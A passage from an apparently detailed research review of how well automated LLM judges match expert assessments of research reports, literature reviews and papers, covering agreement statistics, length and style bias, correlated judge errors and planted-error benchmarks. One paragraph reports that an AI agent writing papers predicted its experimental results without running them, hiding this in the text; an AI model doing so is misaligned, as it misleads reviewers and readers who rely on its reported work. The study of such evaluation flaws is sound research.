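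No single metric predicted the experts' preferences as well as the average did. Answer recall matched them on 47.3% of pairs, the two citation metrics on about 42%, and answer relevance on 34.5%. Replacing the judge made little difference. With five other models or settings from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, the overall score matched the experts on 51.5% to 57.1% of pairs.

### Ties and similar agents

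Each pair has three possible verdicts, including a tie, so the 51.6% agreement shouldn't be compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. Hwang and colleagues counted two nearly equal scores as a tie, and set the threshold so that the judge's scores tied about as often as the experts' did. A pair counts as a disagreement if the judge or the experts, but not both, had a tie.

When the experts disagreed, it was usually because one called a tie and the other picked a winner. Hwang and colleagues attribute their more lenient agreement figure of 82.9% to giving these cases half credit, but half credit can't have produced it. Even if all 45.0% of pairs without agreement were of this kind, the total would only reach 77.5%. Full credit would produce 82.9% if the experts chose opposite winners on 17% of pairs, and excluding these cases would produce it if they did so on 11%. Either way, opposite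 winners would account for less than half of the disagreements.

It also follows that on at least 28% of pairs, one expert called a tie and the other didn't, so the experts called ties on at least 14% of pairs on average. A judge that guessed at random with a plausible tie rate would match an expert on about 33% to 39% of pairs. The judge's 51.6% is clearly better, but still far from reliable.

The choice of agents matters even more. Hwang and colleagues recalculated both rates for subsets of the six:

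| Agents compared | Experts with one another | Judge with experts |
|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA and the fine-tuned model | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| Those two and OpenAI | 57.0% | 44.6% |
| All six | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| All except Elicit | 57.0% | 58.9% |
| ScholarQA, OpenAI and Perplexity | 64.1% | 71.4% |
| ScholarQA and Perplexity | 73.1% | 83.7% |

The experts ranked ScholarQA and the fine-tuned model as the top two and Perplexity last. With the same metrics and experts, the same judge scores anywhere from 43% to 84% depending on which agents are compared, from well below the experts' agreement with one another to well above it. A developer could make a judge look better or worse than human experts just by choosing which agents to include.

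The figures for any two agents are rough, since 600 pairs spread evenly over 15 combinations of agents leave about 40 for each. With 40 pairs, the 95% interval around 43.4% runs from about 28% to 59%, so the judge may have performed at chance level when comparing the two best agents. That is worrying for training, where the judge has to compare several reports by one agent.

### A wider test of single reports

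Agreement on single reports is also low outside ScholarQA-CS2. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) assembled LongJudgeBench, a set of 1,944 judging tasks with expert verdicts. The texts average about 9,250 tokens (words or pieces of words) and include research reports, scientific surveys, creative writing, long chains of reasoning and medical meta-analyses. They tested seven models as judges, one of them in two modes, and gave each a bare prompt, a rubric, a reference text, or both a rubric and a reference text.

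The 32 combinations averaged 56.4% accuracy, and the best, Qwen3-Max with a reference, reached 67.4%. For research reports, accuracy is how often the judge and the human agree when comparing two reports on the same question, and a tie counts as correct only if both rate the pair a tie. On the reports from DeepResearch Bench, the average was 65%, or 71% with a rubric alone, close to the rate Du and colleagues published for their own judge.

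Chen and colleagues then commissioned 640 new reports in Chinese and English, and kept the tables and layout that the DeepResearch Bench data had lost. Average accuracy on these was 45%, and no combination exceeded 57.1%. Accuracy fell partly because Chen and colleagues counted missing verdicts as errors, and several combinations ran out of space for the text or refused questions about criminal law. But a judge that can't read a report in its original format is of little use, and the drop shows that agreement on one benchmark is a poor guide to agreement on another set of reports.

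The test includes GPT-5.2 but not the newer GPT-5.5 that DeepResearch Bench now uses, so current judges may do better. But stronger models were not reliably better judges. With a bare prompt, GPT-5.2 averaged 46%, while the much smaller Qwen3-32B averaged 55% with its thinking mode turned off.

In one failure that Chen and colleagues describe, a user asked how to implement Streamable HTTP, a protocol that Anthropic had recently released. The report mainly described a different Anthropic streaming interface. The judge, Qwen3-Max, treated the two as the same and scored the report 8.85, while the human expert gave it 5.37. In another, a chemist asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The report ran to about 12,000 tokens but spent only a few sentences on orientation. The judge gave it 9.26 and the expert 5.87. Both reports missed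 the point of the question, and the judge failed to detect this, which requires knowledge of the subject. The gaps in scores therefore reflect more than a tendency to score every report generously.

### Near-experts against specialists

If judges miss what only a specialist would notice, they should agree less with specialists than with other researchers. Hwang and colleagues tested this by comparing their near-expert and specialist settings. The table gives Kendall's τ-b on single reports in brackets.

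| Experts' verdict, compared with the judge's | Near-experts, 60 pairs | Specialists, 75 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 65.0% (0.50) | 57.3% (0.25) |
| Average of the four ratings | 66.7% (0.42) | 58.7% (0.33) |
| Answer recall | 58.3% (0.49) | 60.0% (0.21) |
| Answer relevance | 43.3% (0.26) | 54.7% (0.23) |
| Citation precision | 50.0% (0.32) | 50.7% (0.27) |
| Citation recall | 63.3% (0.59) | 53.3% (0.43) |

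Overall agreement with the judge falls from 65.0% for general researchers to 57.3% for specialists. Hwang and colleagues infer that a judge can estimate how a general researcher would assess a report but cannot yet reproduce a specialist's assessment. The main exception is answer relevance, where agreement is 11 points higher for specialists. Its correlation does not rise, however, and τ-b is lower for specialists in every row of the results table.

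The samples are too small to settle the matter. If the pairs were independent, the 95% interval for the 7.7-point drop would run from a 24-point fall to a 9-point rise. But three pairs come from each question and fifteen from each expert, so they are not independent and the real uncertainty is greater. The interval for answer relevance also includes zero.

The two settings differ in more than expertise. The specialists answered different questions, which they had written themselves, and included a fifth expert whose field is mathematics. Hwang and colleagues also had to replace Elicit with the agent Falcon. That change probably raised the judge's agreement, since leaving Elicit out did so in the main setting, but agreement with the specialists was still lower.

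Only one expert judged each question in these settings, so nobody knows how often two specialists would have agreed. The specialists may have seen real faults that the judge missed, or they may have had narrow preferences that another specialist in the same field would not share.

A follow-up gives some support to both explanations. Hwang and colleagues took 20 reports on which the judge and expert disagreed most and showed the experts 151 passages whose relevance was in dispute, with the judge's reasoning where it was available. The experts could keep their own answer, switch to the judge's, or call the difference subjective. Near-experts and specialists both kept their answer about 15% to 17% of the time, but near-experts switched more often, while specialists more often called the difference subjective. The judge's explanation often persuaded near-experts, which suggests that they had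 been unsure of their own answer.

An audit should hide the judge's verdict from its annotators. In *A Tale of Two Graphs*, five annotators saw the judge's marks and reasons for 254 criteria on DeepResearch Bench reports, and called 97.5% of them reasonable. That is far above any agreement rate on the same benchmark when annotators couldn't see the judge's marks. Annotators may accept a mark as reasonable even if they wouldn't have given it themselves, and their assessment is no longer independent once they have read the judge's reasons.

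Agreement also depends on what the experts are asked. In both settings, answer recall matched the experts' overall preference on only about 25% of pairs, but it matched their ratings of coverage on about 60%. Hwang and colleagues tested citations separately by having 15 researchers and the judge assess the same 80 claims. The researchers and the judge agreed 69% of the time on whether a claim was fully supported, and the judge was more lenient in 85% of the disagreements.

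### What experts disagree about

Experts disagree partly because of carelessness or fatigue, and partly because they consistently value different things. Hwang and colleagues compared each expert's medals with the same expert's ratings on the four metrics. One expert's preferences followed relevance and coverage most closely, while another put much more weight on whether citations supported the claims. More raters would average out the carelessness, but averaging experts with different priorities produces a compromise that may not match any one reader's view of a good report.

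Reported rates of agreement among experts vary widely. Hwang and colleagues' survey of other benchmarks lists 68% for OpenScholar and 84% for ResearchQA, where the automated judges' agreement with experts was 50% and 75%. Du and colleagues reported 68.4% agreement among their experts. The studies differ in ties and in the agents compared, so it is hard to say whose experts were more consistent.

In the audit in *The Alien Space of Science*, participants agreed with one another only 58% of the time, which limited how often any judge could agree with them. The 50 participants were recruited online and had postgraduate degrees and a background in computer science or AI. If they erred independently, even a perfect judge could match a participant only 70% of the time, so the automated judge's 68% was close to the maximum. On the same assumption, the 68% implies that the judge sided with the participants'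 common view on 95% of pairs and should have matched the majority of five participants on about 80%. It matched the majority on 8 of the 10 pairs.

The calculation fits the data, but with only ten pairs, many other calculations would fit too. The interval around the judge's 68% is consistent with the judge siding with the common view anywhere from 60% to 100% of the time. If every participant had tossed a coin, two of them would have agreed 50% of the time, with a standard error of 5 points, so the observed 58% is barely distinguishable from chance. The judge's 34 matches in 50 are stronger evidence that some reports really were better, because a judge could match coin tosses more than half the time only by luck.

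In another study, the experts' ratings were too inconsistent to support a conclusion. *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads logs of AI agents at work and reports why they fail. Twelve experts scored 23 findings, 11 from one of its reports and 12 from a rival system's, without knowing which system had produced them. The average scores were 4.25 and 4.22 out of 5, and agreement among the experts was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.10. The average of all twelve experts' scores was more reliable, with an ICC of 0.60. That implies a reliability of about 0.11 for one expert, so reaching 0.80 would take around 32 experts per finding. Agreement may have been low partly because most of the findings were good, which left few differences in quality for the experts to agree on.

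Manglik and colleagues instead measured how useful the reports were. They gave each software engineer one of two reports, again without naming its source, and an hour and a half to improve an agent that edits spreadsheets. The agent originally solved 27.0% of held-out tasks. The six engineers with the rival's report raised this to 43.2% on average, and the six with the new system's report raised it to 57.4%. An automated judge had also preferred the new system in direct comparisons, so here the judge's preference predicted usefulness better than the experts' ratings did.

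This kind of test avoids the disagreement among raters, but everyone in a group had the same report, so the result compares two reports more than two systems. On a harder set of tasks, one group ended about one point above the starting score and the other about one point below. Many research reports also have no outcome that anyone can measure within an afternoon; a policy brief, for example, might take years to prove right or wrong.

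### Is it enough to match the experts' own agreement?

Where no such outcome exists, researchers usually call a judge good enough if it agrees with experts as often as the experts agree with one another. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) turned this idea into a statistical test in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) extended it to the common case where different people mark different items.

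The newer test draws three human marks for each item, replaces one with the model's, and checks whether agreement on the panel suffers. With $R_h$ for Krippendorff's alpha among the humans and $R_m$ for alpha on the mixed panel, the model passes if the data show with 95% confidence that

$$R_m > R_h - 0.1\,(1-R_h)$$

If the humans reach 0.60, the mixed panel must stay above 0.56. Omar and colleagues applied the test to 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, and the models passed in 71 of 201 cases. On one image dataset with known answers, the test accepted 8 of the 9 model setups that were at least as accurate as people and none of the 36 that were less accurate. In a similar comparison, *DeepSurvey* (2026), a project on machine-written literature surveys, reports a kappa of 0.66 for a panel of experts and 0.64 after an automated judge replaced one of them.

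A judge that passes is a reasonable substitute for one more rater of the same kind. But the test becomes too easy to pass when the humans hardly agree. In Manglik and colleagues' study, human alpha was 0.10, so the mixed panel's alpha would only have to stay above 0.01. In simulations, a model that answered at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when agreement is below 0.2.

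Whether a judge passes also depends on who is on the panel. Omar and colleagues simulated a large and a small group of annotators who held different views, and a model that followed the large group usually passed. A panel made up mostly of near-experts could likewise approve a judge that specialists would reject.

A more basic objection is that experts and judges can have the same agreement rate but make different kinds of error. Suppose experts pick the better of two reports 80% of the time and err independently, so any two of them agree on 68% of pairs. A judge that errs on a random 20% of pairs will also agree with each expert 68% of the time. If length doesn't affect the experts and the worse report is longer in 20% of pairs, a judge that errs on exactly those pairs will have the same agreement rate. A majority vote of nine experts would be right on 98% of pairs, but a majority vote of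 nine runs of the length-biased judge would still be right on only 80%, because each run would make the same errors. The judge would also favour an agent that writes long reports, whatever the question. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, used simulations to argue that a machine can agree with people more than they agree with one another. Either imaginary judge could do so if it erred on fewer than 20% of pairs, so a high agreement rate doesn't show which kind of judge a developer has.

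Real judges resemble the biased one more than the random one. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their answers with the majority of 100 people. If the errors of $k$ judges have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, the panel is worth

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\bar\rho}$$

independent votes. The correlation was 0.39, so nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. On the same measure, Kohli puts human annotators at between 4.0 and 5.8. Adding still more judges of this kind could never bring the panel above 2.6.

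Accurate judges can still make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI on pairs of chatbot answers. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56 and coincided 7.7 times as often as independent errors would.

These two experiments used short texts, but longer texts show signs of the same pattern. In Hwang and colleagues' study, different judges' overall scores correlated with one another at 0.73 to 0.92, although each judge matched the experts on little more than half the pairs. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of legal analyses, reports an alpha for comprehensiveness ratings of 0.41 among three judges and 0.09 among three people. Each judge's scores correlated with the average human score at only 0.16 to 0.33. *LitReview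 Arena* (2026), in which experts agreed on the overall usefulness of literature reviews 86% of the time, likewise attributes the judges' agreement with one another to shared preferences.

Experts can share errors with the judge too. If both give higher marks to confident prose, they will agree even when those marks are wrong, and comparing them won't expose the error. Omar and colleagues say this limits every test based on human marks. Only evidence from outside the panel, such as a fact-check or a test of whether the report was useful, can reveal the error.

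Errors that the judge does not share with the experts are easier to find, because developers can look at the pairs on which the experts agree. In Hwang and colleagues' main setting, the judge's rate of agreement with the experts came within four points of the 55.0% rate at which the experts agreed with each other, so it was nearly good enough by the usual standard. But if the published rates count each expert's verdict separately, a judge could have reached 77.5% by matching both experts when they agreed and one of them when they did not. When both experts gave the same verdict, the judge disagreed with them on 38% of pairs. The experts will have agreed on some of those pairs by luck, but disagreement among experts cannot explain the judge's other errors.

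## Where do judges and experts part on depth and synthesis?

Besides correct facts, experts want a research report to organise the subject, explain how its parts relate, and find gaps that aren't obvious. Researchers call this depth or synthesis, and an automated judge can easily mistake other qualities for it.

### What can pass for depth

*RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a report on an oil and gas producer that lists the firm's production, reserves and costs but doesn't compare them with competitors' or explain whether the firm's advantage can last. A literature review can fail in the same way if it summarises fifty papers one after another without saying how their approaches differ.

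When people write, depth often comes with length, fluency and broad coverage, because an author who understands a field has usually read widely and can explain it clearly. A language model can produce all three without the understanding, and only a reader who knows the field can reliably tell the difference. For example, "Future work should test robustness on larger datasets" fits almost any topic in machine learning, but a reader has to follow the topic to know whether a more specific suggestion is new or common knowledge. People can be fooled too, and *LitReview Arena* instructed its annotators not to overvalue fluency, treat many citations as good coverage, or accept generic remarks about future work.

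### Human and machine literature reviews

LitReview Arena took topics from highly cited AI surveys and recruited 105 annotators who had written AI papers, matching each to topics in their own area. The annotators compared two anonymous drafts at a time. The drafts came from human authors and nine AI systems. Annotators judged which draft covered the literature more completely, supported its claims better, organised earlier work more clearly, suggested more important and less obvious research directions, and would be more useful overall as a starting point. For each of these five questions, they could choose a draft, call a tie or reject both, and they made about 3,000 judgements per question.

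The experts ranked the human drafts first on all five questions. On overall utility, machine drafts won only 208 of the 904 comparisons in which the experts picked a winner between a human and a machine draft, or 23%. LitReview Arena converts such results into ratings like those used in chess, where the expected chance that A beats B is

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}$$

The human drafts had a rating of 1669 and the best AI system, GPT-5.2, had 1449, so experts should prefer the human draft about 78% of the time. In a separate comparison, two systems built for literature reviews came closer. On structure, the better one trailed the human drafts by only 12 points, almost an even match.

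An automated judge, Qwen3-235B, then assessed 500 of the same comparisons. It gave the human drafts a rating of 310 and GPT-5.2 a rating of 2490. That gap implies odds of about 280,000 to 1 in GPT-5.2's favor, which 500 comparisons cannot establish. The ranks are more informative, because ratings can grow without limit when one side wins every comparison. The judge ranked the human drafts eighth out of ten, ahead of only GLM 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

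The published rank correlation between the judge and the experts was 0.55 on coverage and 0.43 to 0.47 on the other questions. LitReview Arena concludes that judges can check coverage moderately well but are unreliable on synthesis. To test that conclusion, the last two columns of this table give correlations recalculated from the published ratings.

| Question | Published correlation | Recalculated, all ten | Recalculated, nine AI systems |
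|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Claim support | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.87 |
| Structure | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.98 |
| Research suggestions | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.97 |
| Overall utility | 0.47 | 0.64 | 0.97 |

Most of the disagreement between the judge and the experts is about where to rank the human drafts. Without those drafts, they rank the AI systems almost identically on structure, research suggestions and overall utility. A judge that agreed with the experts about every AI system but ranked the human drafts eighth would have a correlation with the experts of only 0.66 across all ten.

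The recalculated figures for all ten differ from the published ones, perhaps because the published correlations use the experts' votes on only the 500 sampled comparisons. Coverage now has the lowest correlation instead of the highest. On single comparisons, the judge agreed with experts slightly less often about coverage (58.6%) than about research suggestions (62.0%), which also doesn't fit the idea that coverage is the easy part.

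The judge ranked the ten entries in exactly the same order on four of the five questions, and on research suggestions it only swapped two adjacent entries. The differences between the published correlations therefore come almost entirely from changes in the experts' rankings. Under the published prompt, the judge gives all five verdicts in a single answer, which may have led it to base them all on one overall impression.

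Some other judges did better with the same plain prompt, even before the developers calibrated them on expert votes to make LitJudge. GPT-5.4 had a correlation of 0.67 on coverage, 0.72 on structure and 0.77 on research suggestions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached at least 0.70 on all three. GPT-5.4 also reached 0.77 on overall utility, so if the experts ranked the human drafts first, it must have ranked them sixth or higher. Both models, and Llama 4 Maverick, had their lowest correlation on claim support.

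A small biology study fits LitReview Arena's conclusion better. In that study, the plain judge's agreement with experts was 0.74 on coverage but only 0.47 on structure and 0.51 on research suggestions. Judges may therefore be weaker on synthesis in some fields, but the main AI results don't establish this.

### Do the experts agree about depth?

Judges and experts might differ on depth simply because it is a matter of taste. LitReview Arena rejects this explanation, arguing that experts agree with one another more than judges do on structure and research suggestions, but its figures show that judges agree with one another more than experts do. The last column compares Qwen3-235B with a second judge, DeepSeek-V3.2.

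| Question | Judge with experts | Experts with one another | Two judges with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 58.6% | 83.3% | 78.3% |
| Claim support | 55.4% | 55.6% | 74.7% |
| Structure | 59.8% | 63.9% | 74.7% |
| Research suggestions | 62.0% | 55.6% | 73.9% |
| Overall utility | 60.6% | 86.1% | 74.7% |

Experts agree with each other 86% of the time on overall utility, so differences in taste cannot explain why the judge ranks the human drafts eighth. If experts err independently, a perfect judge could match an expert at most 92% of the time on this measure, while the real judge does so 60% of the time. Differences in taste might explain most of the disagreement on research suggestions, where a perfect judge could match an expert at most 67% of the time and the real judge does so 62% of the time. These estimates are rough because the judge received half a mark whenever the experts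 chose neither draft.

The experts' figures may also rest on only about 36 comparisons, since all five are multiples of 1/36. If so, the 95% interval for agreement on research suggestions would run from about 40% to 70%.

If coverage mostly decides experts' overall choice, they could agree on which draft is more useful without agreeing on which has better suggestions. LitReview Arena argues that structure and suggestions matter more, because its rankings of the ten entries on those questions correlate with the overall ranking at 0.99 and 0.96, compared with 0.90 for coverage. But with only ten entries, a few changes of place in the middle and at the bottom account for that difference. In both detailed cases it publishes, the experts' overall choice was the draft with better coverage, even though they preferred the other one's structure. In the case on metrics for medical image analysis, the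 expert found one draft's categories clearer but chose the other because it was broader and connected the choice of metric to clinical risks.

The two judges agreed with each other on research suggestions 74% of the time, compared with 56% for the experts. This doesn't make the judges more reliable, because Kohli found that judges often share errors. Two judges that always chose the machine draft would agree on every comparison with a human draft, but experts who picked a winner would disagree with both judges 77% of the time on overall utility.

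### Judges' preference for machine-written text

The low rank of the human drafts suggests that some judges prefer the way language models write. LitReview Arena did not test this by changing a draft's style while keeping its content fixed, but *LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) did, using machine-learning papers. The researchers first collected 100 human papers submitted to the ICLR conference and had an AI agent write papers on the same keywords. An automated reviewer based on DeepSeek-R1 gave the machine paper the higher score in 66% of pairs and the human paper in 26%. Reviewers based on three other models showed the same preference.

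In the style experiment, a language model rephrased the human papers paragraph by paragraph, with instructions to preserve their content. Rephrasing 40% of the text raised their average score from 5.69 to 5.94 out of 10, an increase nearly as large as the original 0.28-point gap between human and machine papers. Some of the increase may be deserved, since rephrasing can make a paper clearer. Length can't explain the preference for machine papers, because they were shorter.

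Li and colleagues also asked people to compare 15 pairs in which the reviewer had most strongly favoured the machine paper. People preferred the human paper 57% of the time and agreed with the reviewer 33% of the time. Choosing pairs by how strongly the reviewer favoured one paper makes its errors more likely to appear, so the result doesn't show how often it is wrong overall. With only 15 pairs, the preference for human papers could also be due to chance.

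To save time, the agent that produced the machine papers had predicted the results of its experiments instead of running them, which was hard to see in the text. The automated reviewer therefore gave these papers higher scores than real research on the same topics.

It also gave lower scores to human papers whose abstracts contained more negative terms, which were common in work on bias, risks and limitations. Machine papers showed the opposite trend. This is only a correlation, but it is worrying for research reports, which have to say what a field has failed to do when they identify a gap.

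Judges can agree closely with human reviewers when people wrote all the papers. *Style over Substance?* (2026) compared six models with human reviewers on 504 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had an alignment of 0.88 with the human reviewers, compared with 0.84 among the reviewers themselves. Given one accepted and one rejected paper, Sonnet would score the accepted one higher about 71% of the time.

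### Length and padding

In RubricAtlas, Wang and colleagues turned 3,079 Chinese financial reports into checklists of the analyses that experts repeatedly carry out, with 8,160 yes-or-no items in total. Two judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GPT-6-luna, used the checklists to score the completeness of 989 reports by ten agents on a scale from 0 to 100.

Longer reports scored higher under both judges, by 9.2 points per unit of log length with DeepSeek and 5.7 with GPT. A report twice as long would therefore score about 6.4 or 4.0 points more, which is a large difference given that the best and worst agents were only about 10 points apart under DeepSeek and 8 under GPT. But a longer report has room for more analysis, which a completeness score should reward. When Wang and colleagues deleted the passages that answered a particular question, the score on that question fell by about two-thirds under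 both judges, so the scores do depend on content.

To see whether length alone would raise the score, they padded 30 reports with 40% more text, either irrelevant passages or repeated paragraphs. This table shows how much the padded reports' scores differed from the scores the original reports got when scored again.

| Padding | DeepSeek, with 95% interval | GPT, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
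| Irrelevant text | +1.1 (−0.9 to 3.2) | +0.8 (−1.4 to 3.0) |
| Repeated paragraphs | +0.5 (−1.3 to 2.5) | 0.0 (−2.1 to 2.1) |

None of the changes is distinguishable from zero, but the test could easily have missed an effect. If length alone caused the association, 40% more text would add about 3.1 points under DeepSeek and 1.9 under GPT. Only one of the four intervals, the one for repeated paragraphs under DeepSeek, excludes an effect of that size.

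Irrelevant and repeated text is also easy to spot. This test didn't cover a more likely kind of padding, in which an agent elaborates on the topic without adding anything new. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested this with 50 pairs of responses in which the longer version added elaboration but no new facts. Three judges preferred the longer version, with scores of +0.24 to +0.44, where zero means no preference. Claude slightly preferred the shorter one, at −0.12.

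Results for whole documents also vary. In *DEER*, length had almost no association with quality scores across 800 research reports. In *MMReview* (2025), AI reviewers tended to score longer papers higher, but human reviewers did not. Length bias is therefore common but not universal, and developers need to check for it in their own judge.

RubricAtlas also shows that judges agree more on whether an analysis is present than on whether it is sound. The two judges had a kappa of 0.71 on the checklist items, but a median kappa of only 0.16 on ten kinds of flawed argument, such as overstated causal claims. DeepSeek flagged 11,956 flaws and GPT 6,719. The rules for flaws were vaguer than the checklist items, and the judges used different reasoning settings, which may account for part of the gap.

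RubricAtlas's first author, a finance graduate student, marked 300 checklist items without seeing the judges' verdicts. The published agreement rates imply that these marks matched 169 of the 200 verdicts on which the two judges agreed. Agreement between judges was therefore a fairly good guide to whether an analysis was present, though one developer's marks are not an independent expert audit. No comparable check exists for the flaws.

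### Why other benchmarks report better agreement

Other benchmarks report much better agreement on depth. In DRBench Pro, Huang and colleagues' depth scores have an average Spearman correlation of 0.81 with experts' ratings. However, their score measures how far a report follows chains of related topics, so a report can score well without explaining how the topics relate or finding a gap. Wu and colleagues come closer to what experts mean by depth. They assess reasoning and synthesis by comparing pairs of reports against 165 task-specific guidelines, and their judge's overall preferences matched people's on 86% of pairs.

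Both studies compare only machine-written reports. A judge's preference for machine style distorts these comparisons less, because every report has that style. The judge and experts in LitReview Arena agreed closely about the nine AI systems, which fits this explanation. A benchmark without human reports therefore can't show whether its judge would undervalue a good human report, or whether agents have caught up with human experts.

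But a judge can agree well with experts even on a mixture of human and machine texts. LongJudgeBench, a collection of judging tasks by Chen and colleagues, includes 41 computer-science topics, each with one human-written survey and three machine-written ones. With a bare prompt, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's ranking of the surveys' content had a correlation of 0.83 with the experts' ranking, while GPT-5.2's had a correlation of −0.07. One of the machine-written surveys averaged about 2,000 tokens, against more than 23,000 for each of the others, which may have made part of the ranking easy.

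Judges and experts can also disagree when all the reports are machine-written. LongJudgeBench also contains 90 comparisons in which eight annotators with backgrounds in medicine or biology judged machine-written medical reviews for insight. The automated judges averaged 49.8% accuracy on these, no better than guessing. In two-thirds of the comparisons, the competing systems differed only in how they searched for papers, so their reviews were probably similar in quality. When Chen and colleagues swapped the order of the reviews, the automated judges gave inconsistent verdicts on 21% to 56% of pairs.

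The ten entries in LitReview Arena ranged from human drafts to the output of weak language models, and were much easier to tell apart than the similar reports that a single agent writes in training. A judge that does well on LitReview Arena may therefore not do as well on those reports.

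## Can judges find the errors of fact and evidence that experts find?

A judge can prefer the same report as an expert and still miss a false statement in it, so agreement on scores or preferences is weak evidence that a judge catches factual errors. Researchers can test error detection more directly by planting known errors in reports or by asking experts to check an agent's statements one at a time.

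### Four ways a statement can be wrong

Suppose a report states that a drug halves the relapse rate, cites a trial, and concludes that doctors should prescribe the drug to every patient. The trial might not exist, or it might show a reduction of only a fifth. It might show that relapses halved, while larger trials found no effect. Even if the drug halves relapses in adults, it doesn't follow that doctors should give it to children.

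| Question | What the checker needs | Are the report and its sources enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | A working link or a database | Yes, if the judge can look the source up |
| Does the source support the statement? | The text of the source | Yes |
| Is the statement true? | Other research, or the original data | No |
| Does the conclusion follow? | The report's argument and knowledge of the subject | Partly |

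A program can usually settle whether a source exists. *ScientistOne* (2026) describes an audit that looks up each reference in several academic databases. Deciding whether a source supports a statement requires reading the source. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) scores each pairing of a statement with a source as 1 for full support, 0 for partial support and −1 for none. A report with full support for half its pairings and none for the other half would average 0, the same as a report with partial support for every pairing, so the benchmark also reports the share with full support. Full support is still hard for a judge to assess. In the ScholarQA-CS2 study, the judge and researchers agreed only 69% of the time on whether a claim was fully supported.

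A statement can be false even when its cited source supports it. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeepFact* that a source may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked, and that some claims in a report have no citation at all. Checking these claims takes a wider search of the literature.

Some judges don't read the cited sources. Wu and colleagues give their judge the question, the report and the rubric, and tell it that a link doesn't prove a claim is supported. For each criterion, the judge may request one narrow check of an outside fact if the result could change its score. This helps when the judge flags a claim as doubtful, but a plausible false statement may never prompt a request.

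### Planting errors in reports and research logs

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) traces planting errors to mutation testing in software engineering, in which programmers deliberately insert bugs to see whether their tests detect them. According to *MAWILE* (2026), Doddapaneni and colleagues tested judges this way in 2024 by adding known faults to the responses being assessed. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) extends the method to deep-research agents with the REFLECT benchmark, by researchers at Yale University and IBM Research.

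REFLECT started with reports and research logs from existing agents. For each error type, it checked that the chosen passage didn't already contain the error, then had a language model insert it and leave everything else unchanged. Two annotators with graduate-level expertise in language processing verified that the edited version contained the intended error, that the original did not, and that the edit had introduced no other major fault. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.86. Any other errors in the originals appear in both versions, so they shouldn't affect the comparison.

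The benchmark has 472 pairs. In 140, the error is in the agent's reasoning, such as a fabricated finding or a search that repeats itself. In 132, it is in the agent's use of tools, such as a search that drops one of the user's conditions. The other 200 are pairs of final reports. Of these pairs, 83 contain errors of fact or evidence: an invented fact, a citation that doesn't support its claim, or a conclusion without enough evidence. The rest have faults such as missing content, irrelevant material, incoherence or poor writing.

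Fourteen models used a rubric to score the two versions separately. A model succeeded on a pair only if it gave the original a strictly higher score. The table shows six of the fourteen models.

| Judge | Reasoning | Tool use | Reports | Reports with errors of fact or evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26.4% | 54.5% | 47.5% | 51.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% | 27.3% | 46.5% | 43.4% |
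| GPT-5.4 | 37.1% | 50.8% | 38.0% | 33.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.3% | 53.0% | 35.0% | 37.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1% | 28.0% | 32.5% | 30.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0% | 1.5% | 39.5% | 34.9% |

The best results were 45.7% on reasoning, 54.5% on tool use and 47.5% on reports. No judge did well on all three. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, did best on reasoning and came within two pairs of the best on reports, but it caught only about a quarter of the tool-use errors.

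### Why 50% is not the chance level

It is tempting to read 47.5% as worse than a coin toss, but equal scores count as failures here. If a judge gives both versions the same score on a share $t$ of pairs and guesses on the rest, its expected accuracy is

$$\frac{1-t}{2}$$

A judge that gave equal scores on 60% of pairs and guessed on the rest would succeed on 20% of all pairs. Equal scores must be common, because the two versions differ in only one passage and the judge scores each dimension with a whole number from 1 to 5. Qwen3-32B succeeded on none of the 140 reasoning pairs. Picking a version at random would have succeeded on about 70, so Qwen3-32B almost certainly gave both versions the same score nearly every time.

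Two very different judges could therefore both have an accuracy of 47.5%. A judge that ties on 45% of pairs prefers the faulty version on only 7.5%, so it is right 86% of the time when it picks one. A judge that ties on 5% prefers the faulty version as often as the original, which is no better than chance.

Counting ties as failures still makes sense for a judge used in training. Under GRPO, two reports with the same score receive the same advantage, so the agent isn't penalized for an error that leaves the score unchanged. In a further test, judges had to score the original above all of its four to seven faulty versions, and their accuracy fell, especially on research logs.

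### Whole reports against single passages

One false sentence may be too small a change to move a long report's overall score. REFLECT tested this by having four judges score the altered passage instead of the whole report.

| Judge | Whole report, rubric | Passage, rubric | Whole report, no rubric | Passage, no rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 38.0% | 55.3% | 32.0% | 34.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 32.5% | 56.9% | 12.5% | 23.2% |
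| Qwen3-32B | 39.5% | 45.5% | 14.5% | 37.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.5% | 34.0% | 10.5% | 25.4% |

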